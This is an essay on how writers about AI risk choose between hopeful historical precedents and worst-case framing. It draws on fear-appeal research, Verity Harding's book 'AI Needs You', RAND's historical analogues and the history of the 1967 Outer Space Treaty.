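# Constructive precedents and worst-case framing in public writing about AI

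## The choice a writer on AI risk faces

Public writing about AI risk consists of the books, articles and talks that explain to general readers how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and what people could do about it. Few readers have any experience of the gravest harms, so writers rely on comparisons. Some use a *constructive precedent*, a past case in which a risky or contested technology came under workable rules after real conflict, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Others use *worst-case framing*, which means opening with the most severe outcome they think possible or likely, or building the whole text on it, often by invoking the atomic bomb or human extinction.

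The dangers of AI vary, and a precedent that suits one may suit another badly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which likens AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, lists runaway automation, autonomous agents that lack alignment (roughly, aims that match what people want), and the use of AI for biological or cyber attacks. The most extreme danger is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some critics of the industry care more about harms already under way, such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias.

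### Framing

*Framing* means presenting a subject so that some features stand out more than others, which can change how readers judge it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave communication research its standard definition and wrote that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War, in which reporters treated a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy.

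The best-known demonstration, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, so that the certain option meant 400 deaths.

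That experiment is a slightly misleading guide to writing about AI risk. Its two wordings contain identical facts, so the change in people's choices looks like an error. But a writer who replaces IVF with the atomic bomb as a precedent changes the facts as well as the emphasis, so a reader who reacts differently may be reasoning well. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs to the text.

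In AI debates, frames differ most visibly in their remedies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity if development continues as it is, wants an international halt or strict control. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms, wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such narratives can narrow the range of policies governments consider.

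### What a historical comparison does in an argument

During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower that the Egyptian leader Nasser was behaving as Hitler had in the 1930s. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes the letter, which is a compact example of the whole technique. Eden recast a quarrel over a canal as a story that every reader of the time knew. The story implied a forecast, that Nasser's early moves would lead to larger ones as Hitler's had, and a remedy, which was to act at once without waiting for proof of Nasser's intentions.

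The same event can lead to different forecasts depending on which precedent a person compares it to. Mumford recounts that the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush complained that everyone around him was thinking of the Gulf War, which would lead the public to expect something swift and spectacular. Bush wanted Americans to prepare for a long war and took Vietnam as his reference. Mumford distinguishes comparisons that help someone reach a decision from those that help justify one, and a reader usually cannot tell from the text which kind they are reading.

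Comparisons also suggest remedies. People who call for "an FDA for AI" have in mind an agency that, like the US Food and Drug Administration, checks products before companies sell them. An article from the Rockefeller Foundation warns that comparisons like this emphasise some features of AI and obscure others. A single history can also suggest several remedies, depending largely on which episode the writer picks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and notes that people have used that one domain to propose an international inspectorate, a crash government programme and a shared research laboratory.

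Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that scholars use it in ways that do not require a close likeness: to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what to avoid, and to get ambitious proposals taken seriously by pointing to similar ones that statesmen once took seriously. This seems right for those uses, but a forecast that AI will probably turn out as some earlier technology did requires the two to be alike in whatever features decided the earlier outcome.

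### Three meanings of "positive"

People who ask for more positive writing about AI can mean quite different things by it.

A writer on AI can be positive in three ways. The first is to praise AI's benefits, as Andreessen does in his manifesto, where he claims that more technology can solve any material problem and treats caution as an enemy. The second is to describe a hopeful future. DAIR imagines technology that serves marginalised communities and that they help to design, while another writer might imagine cured diseases and a good tutor for every child. The third is to recount a past success in governing a technology.

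Only a past success in governance is a constructive precedent, and unlike the others, it is something a sceptic can check. Anyone can look up whether a treaty came into force, who opposed it and whether governments kept to it, whereas nobody can yet check a picture of 2050. A constructive precedent also need not present the technology favourably. The ozone case is about dangerous chemicals, and a writer can use it while believing that AI is even more dangerous.

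### The two arguments

The argument for constructive precedents is that they counter discouragement. Someone who hears that AI could cause a catastrophe, and who has never seen a society restrain a powerful technology, has little reason to think that a letter, a vote or a change of career would matter. A true account of people who argued for years, sometimes lost and still secured a working rule shows that restraint is possible. It also shows that officials, campaigners and philosophers often did the work, so readers without technical training can see how they might contribute.

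The opposing argument is that the comparison misleads people about the size of the problem. Where past efforts succeeded, people could generally see a first set of rules fall short and then improve it, but after extinction nobody would be left to do so. A reader who thinks of AI as similar to fertility treatment will expect a danger of familiar size that develops slowly enough for committees to keep up, and will support measures suited to that danger. If the danger is much greater, those measures will fail no matter how many people support them. No list of past cases can include human extinction, the outcome these critics fear most, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

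### Threat, efficacy and avoidance

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a serious threat. The standard psychological account of how people respond to fear appeals is the extended parallel process model. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) and applied it to warnings about environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

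In the model, a reader first appraises the threat, asking how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems minor or unlikely, the reader goes no further and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health and environmental officials said that 80 million households should test for it. Tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded because people did not think the gas was a serious danger to them.

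If the threat does seem serious, the reader then considers *efficacy*, the belief that a proposed action would work (response efficacy) and that people are able to take it (self-efficacy). As long as efficacy outweighs threat, the reader acts to reduce the hazard, which Witte calls danger control. For example, a person who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen puts it on.

Past a critical point, where threat outweighs efficacy, the reader turns to fear control. The hazard looks unstoppable, so the reader tries to manage the unpleasant feeling instead, by not thinking about the subject, playing it down or deciding that the author is manipulating them. The model therefore predicts avoidance when threat is high and efficacy is low. It also predicts that a more frightening message can make matters worse: if threat rises while efficacy stays fixed, a reader who was coping may give up.

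In Witte's model, readers fall back on past experience and prior beliefs when a message contains nothing about efficacy. Most people have some experience of sunscreen, but hardly anyone has helped restrain a new technology. A precedent could fill that gap by describing people who did.

The model also fits politics awkwardly because Witte lists angry protest by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as a form of fear control, alongside denial. That may be reasonable when the recommended action is to wear sunscreen or use a condom. But for AI, protest and pressure on governments are among the few things ordinary citizens can do, and a frightened reader who joins a march has arguably done something to control the danger.

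The broader research on fear appeals supports a milder version of the prediction. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. Messages with efficacy statements worked better, but those without them still had some of the intended effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against the idea that a frightening text with no remedy drives readers away, but it does not quite refute Witte. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, whereas Witte's model concerns what readers believe, and someone who reads an alarming leaflet about breast cancer may already think that screening works. Readers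 of an alarming text about AI probably have less prior confidence that any remedy works.

Across 158 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of it made no detectable difference. This mildly supports using constructive precedents, which are mostly evidence that a response can work. But 80% of the messages were about health. In the 11 comparisons on environmental topics, which resemble AI more closely because one person's action has so little effect on the outcome, the average effect of fear appeals was close to zero.

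### An example with invented numbers

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the chance that a reader acts equals their belief in the danger multiplied by their belief that action helps, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text | Belief in the danger | Belief that action helps | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
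| Text built on a precedent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Worst-case text with a more credible remedy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Precedent that makes the danger look more ordinary | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, the precedent does better, although its readers are only half as worried. If the worst-case readers' belief in action rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the order reverses. It also reverses if the worst-case text stays as it was and the precedent lowers belief in the danger from 0.3 to 0.2. Because such small shifts change the result, their size has to be measured by testing actual messages on actual readers.

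The obvious goal is a text that achieves 0.6 and 0.5 together, for a product of 0.30. Much of the dispute is over whether such a text can exist. Defenders of precedents think a writer can state the danger at full strength and then show that people have acted on dangers before. Their critics expect the second step to undo part of the first. Under Witte's model, the first step could also undermine the second, because enough fear lowers the belief in action. At 0.9 and 0.1, the product falls to 0.09.

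### Selection on the outcome, and two standards for judging a text

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing examples because they ended well (or badly), which biases any lesson about how likely that ending is. Suppose only five of fifty contested technologies had ever come under workable rules. A writer could still fill a book with accurate accounts of how those five succeeded, and readers might conclude that the odds are good, though the book would give them no evidence about the odds. Its lessons about method would also be shaky, since the same tactics may have failed in the cases it left out. This concern applies to Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*, which draws on past successes, and equally to a writer who collects only disasters. Comparison with a single case raises a related problem. Hatz reports scholars' warnings that the nuclear record is only one case, may be biased, and offers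 no way to see how events would otherwise have gone.

One success, even a hand-picked one, is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever govern a dangerous technology, but it cannot support the claim that people usually manage to.

How much this matters depends on whether one judges a text by its persuasiveness or its accuracy. A persuasive text changes readers' attitudes or gets them to do what the writer recommends. Research on fear appeals generally uses this standard, and Tannenbaum and colleagues explicitly define "effectiveness" as more persuasion than in a comparison group. An accurate text leaves readers with true beliefs about the danger, the history and the prospects of action. A text can meet one standard and fail the other. The formula in the invented example leaves out the true size of the danger, so the chances of acting would be the same whatever the evidence supported.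 If it supported 0.3, the worst-case text would have frightened readers too much, and if it supported 0.6, the precedent would have left them too calm.

Accuracy is the harder standard to apply, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe and informed people disagree widely about it. A reader can still check whether the events happened as the writer describes them, whether the rules achieved what the writer says they did, and whether the writer explains how the old case differs from AI.

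## Verity Harding's "AI Needs You" and its choice of examples

The book *AI Needs You* (Harding, 2024) makes the fullest case for constructive precedents. Verity Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister, then worked on security policy at Google, and in April 2016 became the first global head of policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University. A paperback with a new foreword came out in September 2025 (Princeton University Press, *AI Needs You*, 2025).

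Harding draws her examples from the space race, IVF and the internet. They are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research, and the growth of ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. She rejects the comparison with the atomic bomb, which Princeton University Press describes as the "dominant narrative" about AI's arrival.

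### The argument

Harding sets out her reasoning in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a short summary of the book. She starts by arguing that technology is never neutral, because politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how a society receives and regulates the result. The US Defense Department, for instance, paid for much of the early research behind the internet. She says the same is true of AI, which also reproduces human flaws because people build it.

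She then turns to history, focusing more on politics than engineering. She is more interested in how the United States and the Soviet Union came to sign a treaty than in which country had better satellites. In all three histories, she sees scientists and politicians working with the public to steer a technology towards the common good. She concludes that everyone, including people with no technical training, has a part to play in deciding what AI is for.

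That conclusion contains two claims, that non-experts are entitled to take part and that they are able to. The first follows fairly directly from her starting point that political choices already shape AI. Somebody is making those choices, and an engineer has no special claim to decide what a society should want. Evidence for the second has to come from the histories. There is good evidence in them for people who are not engineers, since a philosopher led the IVF inquiry and Harding credits ICANN to "normal people in meeting rooms".

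Harding's examples do this less well for the general public. In his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman finds a strong "great man of history" thread in her account, where success in space depends on three American presidents, IVF on the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and much of the internet story on Senator Al Gore. Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book for the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, complains that Harding's "we" means official society and that the book never mentions the labour movement.

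In terms of Witte's model, the book makes a strong case that rules can work but a weaker one that the reader can help bring them about. Going by Bigsby and Albarracín's results, this may make it only slightly less persuasive, but it is a real gap in a book titled "AI Needs You".

### The four principles

Harding draws four principles from the histories: AI should be peaceful in intent, embrace limitations, put purpose before profit, and rest on society's trust. Each principle corresponds to a chapter. One chapter covers space, one covers IVF, and two cover the internet, one before and one after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

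Harding takes her example of peaceful intent from the Outer Space Treaty. As Aylett reports, she applies it to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Harding argues that if rivals could agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit at the height of the Cold War, they can agree to ban autonomous weapons too.

The principle of embracing limitations comes from IVF, where setting a firm boundary allowed research to continue within it. Harding thinks that, of the book's examples, the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s most resemble today's arguments about AI, because people then also feared corporate influence, an unknown future and a change in what it means to be human. Chesterman doubts that the likeness goes far enough. Unlike a general AI system, fertility treatment has a purpose that can be stated briefly, which is to help people have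 a child. This unusual clarity makes it easier to agree on what lies outside that purpose.

The other two principles come from the history of the internet, which began with open ideals and drifted towards commerce and surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that democracies were also abusing their power to watch people online, while companies had built their business on collecting personal data. Harding writes that AI is being built amid "shattered trust". Her choice of examples therefore includes a failure as well as successes.

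The principles are much vaguer than the rules they draw on. A laboratory can tell whether an embryo is more than 14 days old, but a company would struggle to tell whether its chatbot embraces limitations. Readers who want to know what to ask of a government will learn more from the histories than from the principles.

### Why she chose difficult successes

Harding comes closest to explaining her choice of examples when she discusses the space treaty in her summary. Countries agreed to it when the world was unstable and nuclear war was a real threat, and she takes this as proof that compromise is possible even then. Her argument depends on that difficulty, because if she had chosen an easy success, a sceptic could reply that AI is harder. That reply is more awkward to make about an agreement between two enemies who were each preparing to destroy the other.

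She also believes a bad comparison can do damage. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she says people are making the AI arms race real by using the analogy, and that in an arms race anything goes. But in The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, she concedes there is "some truth" in the idea of a race that someone must win.

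The argument from difficulty is about what the evidence can prove, while the argument about arms races is about how a description affects the people who hear it. A comparison can be both harmful and accurate, so the damage done by talk of a race is not evidence that no race exists.

### Her view of extinction, and how much depends on it

In May 2023, while writing the book, Harding published *Beware the Squirrel* (Harding, 2023), an essay on the fear that AI will kill everyone. It contains her plainest reason for refusing worst-case framing: a frightening article would be easier to write, but she does not think it would be true. In a passage quoted at length in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding*, she goes further and predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will not cause human extinction. In a July 2024 interview, she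 again said she did not share the view that AI would overtake people and kill them.

In the same essay, Harding calls current and upcoming AI systems dangerous. She worries that organisations will use AI where it does not work, where it should not replace human judgement, or in ways that upset the relationship between a democratic government and its citizens.

Harding anticipates the objection that even a 0.01% chance of wiping out humanity would justify doing everything possible to prevent it. She answers that funds for research on AI safety and ethics are limited, so focusing on a danger with "very little evidence, if any" takes money from more urgent work.

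The scarcity is real, but it is not a sufficient argument by itself. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction equals 800,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. To prefer other work, a funder would have to think that the chance is far smaller, that research could hardly reduce it, or that the other work would prevent comparable harm. The budget argument therefore depends on her low estimate of the danger and does not independently support it. She made that estimate six months after ChatGPT's release, based on the evidence available then.

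Harding's rejection of the atomic bomb as an example depends heavily on her view of whether AI might kill everyone. Someone who thought it might would need a strong reason to avoid the one famous technology that people already associate with that outcome.

The Outer Space Treaty dealt with nuclear weapons, a danger comparable in scale to the worst fears about AI, and governments agreed to it before any weapon in orbit had harmed anyone. This makes it a valuable precedent for writers who think the first AI catastrophe could also be the last, and they could arguably make more of it than Harding does.

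IVF is a usable precedent but needs more care. A writer who fears extinction could borrow the idea of setting a limit in advance, but not the timetable, because Britain passed its law on embryo research in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth. The internet is the least suitable of the three because its early developers faced no obvious threat to human life and could release something, see what went wrong and fix it later.

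Someone who thinks the danger is high could therefore use most of Harding's material, provided they also said how much more is at stake with AI. They would have to give up the impression that AI belongs naturally among technologies that were controversial but never threatened to kill everyone.

### Did she pick the winners?

The obvious objection is that Harding chose her examples by their outcomes. Chesterman calls her starting point, the Second World War, somewhat arbitrary, and notes that she largely confines herself to the United States and Britain. One way to test this objection is to look at comparable cases she left out.

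Chesterman's essay also reviews Waqar Zaidi's history of failed attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control between 1920 and 1950. In the 1930s and 1940s, British and American internationalists proposed a world air force to deter aggression. By 1944 enthusiasm for it had faded, and the United Nations Charter instead committed member states to negotiate agreements to supply forces to the Security Council, but no state has ever concluded one. The efforts to control aviation and atomic energy still influenced the more modest oversight that exists today.

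These failed attempts resemble some current proposals for AI more closely than IVF does, because they too sought to place a powerful technology under international authority. Much of the atomic attempt took place after 1945, so Harding's starting date does not exclude it. She leaves out the bomb because she thinks it is the wrong comparison, but this means she also omits the best-known failed attempt at international control.

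Chesterman also argues that the successes Harding cites look worse today. He calls them "curious examples" because private interests now drive space exploration, with Elon Musk dominant in the American programme; reproductive rights bitterly divide the United States; and the open internet has made surveillance easier.

Not all of these objections count against Harding. Musk's rockets do not undo the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which Aylett says has held so far. The American dispute over IVF even supports her case, because Britain, her model, took the issue out of party politics and the United States did not. The criticism of the internet is fair, but much of it already appears in Harding's book.

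### Collections that include failures

Michael Vermeer chose his examples differently in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. He examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI, and also because they differ from one another. He did not select for successful governance, and the results vary widely.

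| Technology | How its governance turned out | What Vermeer takes from it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Mixed: ten states have acquired the weapons, where President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s, but the risk of nuclear war remains | A possible model if AI is very dangerous, costly to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track |
| Internet | Mostly successful, under private bodies that work by consensus | A possible model if AI poses minimal risks |
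| Encryption | Failed, after some early agreement | A warning against relying on control of software |
| Genetic engineering | A voluntary pause in the 1970s held, but a scientist later broke the rules on editing embryos | A possible model if AI is dangerous and easy to build |

A book of hopeful precedents would leave out a case like US export controls on encryption. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad obtained these products anyway, while American software companies probably lost customers to foreign rivals. Manufacturers also deliberately weakened the versions they built for export, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023.

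Genetic engineering is an even more useful example, because a voluntary pause on research succeeded there once and a similar one later failed. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming. Four decades later, scientists called for a similar pause on altering the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies anyway, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

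Vermeer attributes the difference to the debates themselves. The 1970s researchers were a fairly small community discussing technical questions of safety, whereas the later argument involved ethics, larger commercial interests and many more parties. AI looks more like the later case on that description, and Vermeer notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause in AI research. A writer who looked only at Asilomar would learn that scientists can agree to stop, but would need to compare it with the later failure to get an idea of when they will. Selecting successes can therefore hide the conditions on which success depended, as well as make a writer too hopeful.

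Vermeer's rule is itself biased towards histories that are already famous. Four cases cannot show how often governance succeeds, and he does not claim that they can. He ends by quoting a remark that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half.

Writers on AI policy often talk of a *warning shot*, an event serious enough to alert people to a greater danger but not itself a global catastrophe. Some expect one to bring governments together, but nuclear accidents have done so unevenly. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led about 140,000 people to leave their homes and changed American regulation, but produced no treaty. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments concluded two binding conventions within five months, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same maximum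 severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

Severity alone evidently does not explain this. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and its source was clear. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the experts and lawyers to draft an agreement quickly. COVID-19 was a far greater disaster, but governments disagreed about its origin and put their own populations first. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without strong means of enforcement.

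A few disasters cannot establish a rule, but these are a problem for both styles of writing about AI. They count against the hope that a sufficiently frightening event will force governments to cooperate. They also suggest that Harding, in emphasizing leadership and public involvement, neglects the importance of institutions that exist before the crisis. AI has few such institutions. Chesterman points out that the UN secretary-general once welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, but the digital compact that member states adopted in 2024 did not mention such an agency.

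### What the examples can prove

The best defense of Harding's hand-picked examples is that they show success is possible, not that it is likely. In her summary, she mostly stays within this claim, writing that people have managed great change peacefully before and that "we can do it again." Zaidi's example of the failed air force does not contradict that.

Harding sometimes makes a stronger claim, that the three histories tend to follow a similar hopeful course. That pattern may simply reflect how she chose the three cases.

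Harding's cases also differ from AI in ways that may matter. Aylett points out that in the 1960s only two relatively stable powers could reach space, whereas international politics is now much more chaotic. Aylett and Chesterman both object that ICANN has a very narrow task. It settles who holds which internet address but has no say over what people do online. With AI, most people want to govern how it is used.

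Harding gives another reason for caution. One of her main lessons from space is that steering a technology takes powerful political leadership, but she writes that both the political will and the capacity to lead for the benefit of humanity are missing today. This makes the book more sober than the publisher's promise of an "achievable future" might suggest, and it gives readers the more definite task of pressing for that leadership.

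### Reviews

Most reviewers liked the book, and their reservations were largely about its hopefulness. Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, called it "eminently readable" but thought Harding argued "perhaps a bit too hopefully" that AI need not become a geopolitical battlefield. Halpern was thinking of commercial power, and reported that technology companies spent more than 100 million euros in a single year trying to persuade the European Union to make its AI rules voluntary. She also noted that a body like ICANN would lack a government's means of enforcement. Princeton University Press's page of review extracts includes her praise but omits her reservation.

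The same page quotes more favorable opinions. In The Guardian, Gaby Hinsliff agreed with Harding that the story of AI does not have to end in catastrophe. Kirkus, an American review magazine, called her optimism "tempered by experience and knowledge". The economist Jason Furman, in an endorsement, welcomed the book as an alternative to "doomerism and blind optimism". Endorsements deserve less weight than reviews. One of the most enthusiastic came from Harding's former boss, Nick Clegg, who was by then a senior executive at Meta, a company that builds AI.

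Despite his criticisms, Chesterman called the book an urgent challenge to the passivity of people and governments. He found it most compelling where Harding argues that innovators alone should not decide the future.

The most revealing response to *AI Needs You* may be Simon Cocking's in Irish Tech News. He enjoyed the book and thought it well informed, but it left him "a little depressed" because he doubted that people could deal with the problems it describes. He wrote that humanity had heard repeated warnings about global warming and had repeatedly failed to act in its own interest. He is only one reader, but plenty of others will think of the same counterexample, and the book's three successes from the last century do not rebut it.

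## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

Harding's claim that rivals can compromise rests mostly on the Outer Space Treaty, because it is the only one of her three histories that centers on an agreement between enemies. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit and bars countries from claiming the moon. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 27 January 1967, while American troops in Vietnam were fighting forces armed by the Soviet Union.

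### How it came about

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to another continent, and American military planners were soon considering satellites armed with nuclear bombs. Western governments had proposed an inspection system for space objects two months before the launch, but the two sides made no progress for six years. According to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union would not restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. Western governments refused because that would have weakened their defences on Earth.

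Meanwhile, both countries exploded nuclear weapons in space. In *The Cosmic Bomb*, a chapter of his history of American space diplomacy, Buono (2025) counts five American tests and four Soviet ones between 1958 and 1962. The largest, Starfish Prime, took place 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962, and people in Hawaii watched the night sky turn green, then pink, then deep red. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*).

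That same month, President Kennedy began to remove one obstacle to a ban by asking whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every agreement. He rejected the unanimous advice of a committee of officials, who opposed any ban on weapons in space. They pointed out that the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit, and they feared that foreign inspectors would learn about its secret spy satellites.

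In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the following summer they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in space. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that the Soviet government was wary of inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his country wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

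Kennedy spoke there the next day. He accepted the offer to negotiate and invited the Soviet Union to join an expedition to the moon, as Smith (1963) reported for the news agency UPI in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. The joint expedition never happened, but on 17 October the General Assembly unanimously called on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.

A General Assembly resolution is not binding in the way a treaty is. The approach of a moon landing revived the matter. In early 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the moon, and American officials worried that astronauts might arrive before there was any rule against territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and the American and Soviet governments both submitted drafts in June. In *A Celestial Magna Carta*, another chapter of the same history, Buono reports the American ambassador's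 recollection that the drafts agreed on about 80% of the substance. Both sides had copied earlier agreements, sometimes word for word.

The Americans and Soviets settled their remaining differences by trading concessions. The Americans wanted access to moon bases at any time, while the Soviets wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one power to offer the same to the other. The Soviets dropped their demand, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice. The General Assembly approved the text in December 1966, the US Senate voted for it by 88 to 0 in April 1967, and it came into force on 10 October.

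### What it forbids and what it leaves open

Article IV contains the main prohibition. Countries promise not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, and not to station such weapons anywhere else in space. The rules for the moon and other celestial bodies are stricter and prohibit most kinds of military activity.

| Activity | Status under the treaty |
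|---|---|
| Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbidden (Article IV) |
| Building a military base or testing any weapon on the moon | Forbidden (Article IV) |
| Claiming territory on the moon or another celestial body | Forbidden (Article II) |
| Firing a nuclear missile that passes through space | Allowed |
| Putting a conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed |
| Using satellites to spy or to support armed forces | Allowed |

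The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* mentions analysts who read the treaty's many references to peace as a ban on all weapons in space. The text does not support this reading well, because Article IV applies the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" only to the moon and other celestial bodies. During the negotiations, India called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous".

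Two days before the signing, the Soviet military exposed another gap in the treaty by successfully testing a missile that could travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit and then drop its warhead. The missile could approach the United States from the south, which American radar did not cover. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the test did not violate the treaty because the missile did not complete an orbit. Some American officials disagreed, but as Buono explains, the government did not want to damage the treaty over a weapon it considered inferior to ordinary missiles.

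Article VI has aged better than the rest of the treaty. It makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space, and requires the country to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Few companies operated in space in 1967, but companies now launch most satellites.

### Why both sides signed

Neither side expected to lose much by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, because a bomb in orbit was less accurate and more expensive than a missile fired from land or a submarine. The deputy defence secretary, Cyrus Vance, told sceptical senators that the Soviet Union could hide a few nuclear weapons in orbit, but that so few would not be a significant threat.

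Both sides also stood to gain. The United States wanted to fly spy satellites over other countries without asking permission, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the treaty as a package that gave it the legal right to do so. According to an article by the reference publisher EBSCO, the Soviet Union had been losing the contest for world opinion and wanted to take the initiative on arms control. EBSCO also notes that in the mid-1960s nobody knew which country would reach the moon first. A ban on territorial claims therefore protected each country from the other claiming the moon if it got there first.

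Compliance was hard to check. The U.S. Department of State says the government supported the 1963 resolution because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. Such tracking could find a satellite but not show whether it carried a bomb. Porteous found that the one American programme designed to inspect satellites at close range never flew a mission, and that the government cut its funding as priorities shifted during the Vietnam War. The treaty lets countries inspect one another's bases on the moon, but not satellites in orbit, where a hidden weapon was far more likely.

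Sceptics concluded that the two powers had given up nothing. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space peaceful. Buono replies that the bargaining was harder than the unanimous votes suggest, and that the US Air Force had serious ambitions for weapons in space, which he thinks the treaty may have helped restrain. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly argued to the Senate in 1967 that world opinion would weigh on any government thinking of breaking the treaty.

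The evidence for that restraint is weak. The Soviet Union stopped testing its part-orbit missile in 1971, but a Russian military report written twenty years later suggests this was because the United States had no effective missile defences, so there was little need for a weapon to get round them. The absence of nuclear weapons in orbit during the treaty's first few decades is therefore little evidence of whether it could hold back a government that badly wanted them.

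### Fear of nuclear war

The people who made the treaty had the atomic bomb constantly in mind, although Harding offers the treaty as an alternative to the bomb's story. After Sputnik, many lawyers argued that governments had failed to control nuclear weapons in the 1940s because the law had lagged behind the technology, and that governments must not repeat the mistake in space. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned of a "grim game" in which each new space weapon would prompt another to defeat it. *The Beginnings of Cooperation*, from the Digital Public Library of America, calls the Cuban missile crisis the catalyst for cooperation in space between the United States and the Soviet Union.

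Fear is only part of the explanation, though. Kennedy questioned the need for inspection three months before the Cuban missile crisis. Both countries had also feared nuclear war throughout the years when their talks failed, and they made progress only after the Americans stopped demanding inspection and the Soviets stopped demanding the closure of foreign bases. By 1966 the immediate worry was a scramble for territory on the moon, which was much less frightening than nuclear war.

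The negotiators also had a constructive precedent. In 1959 twelve countries had agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica and leave it open to scientists. President Eisenhower proposed applying the same principles to space in 1960, and President Johnson drew on them again in 1966. With a disaster to avoid and a working agreement to copy, the negotiators had reason to believe in both the threat and the remedy, in Witte's terms. But they were officials with the power to act, so their example is weak evidence about how ordinary readers respond to either.

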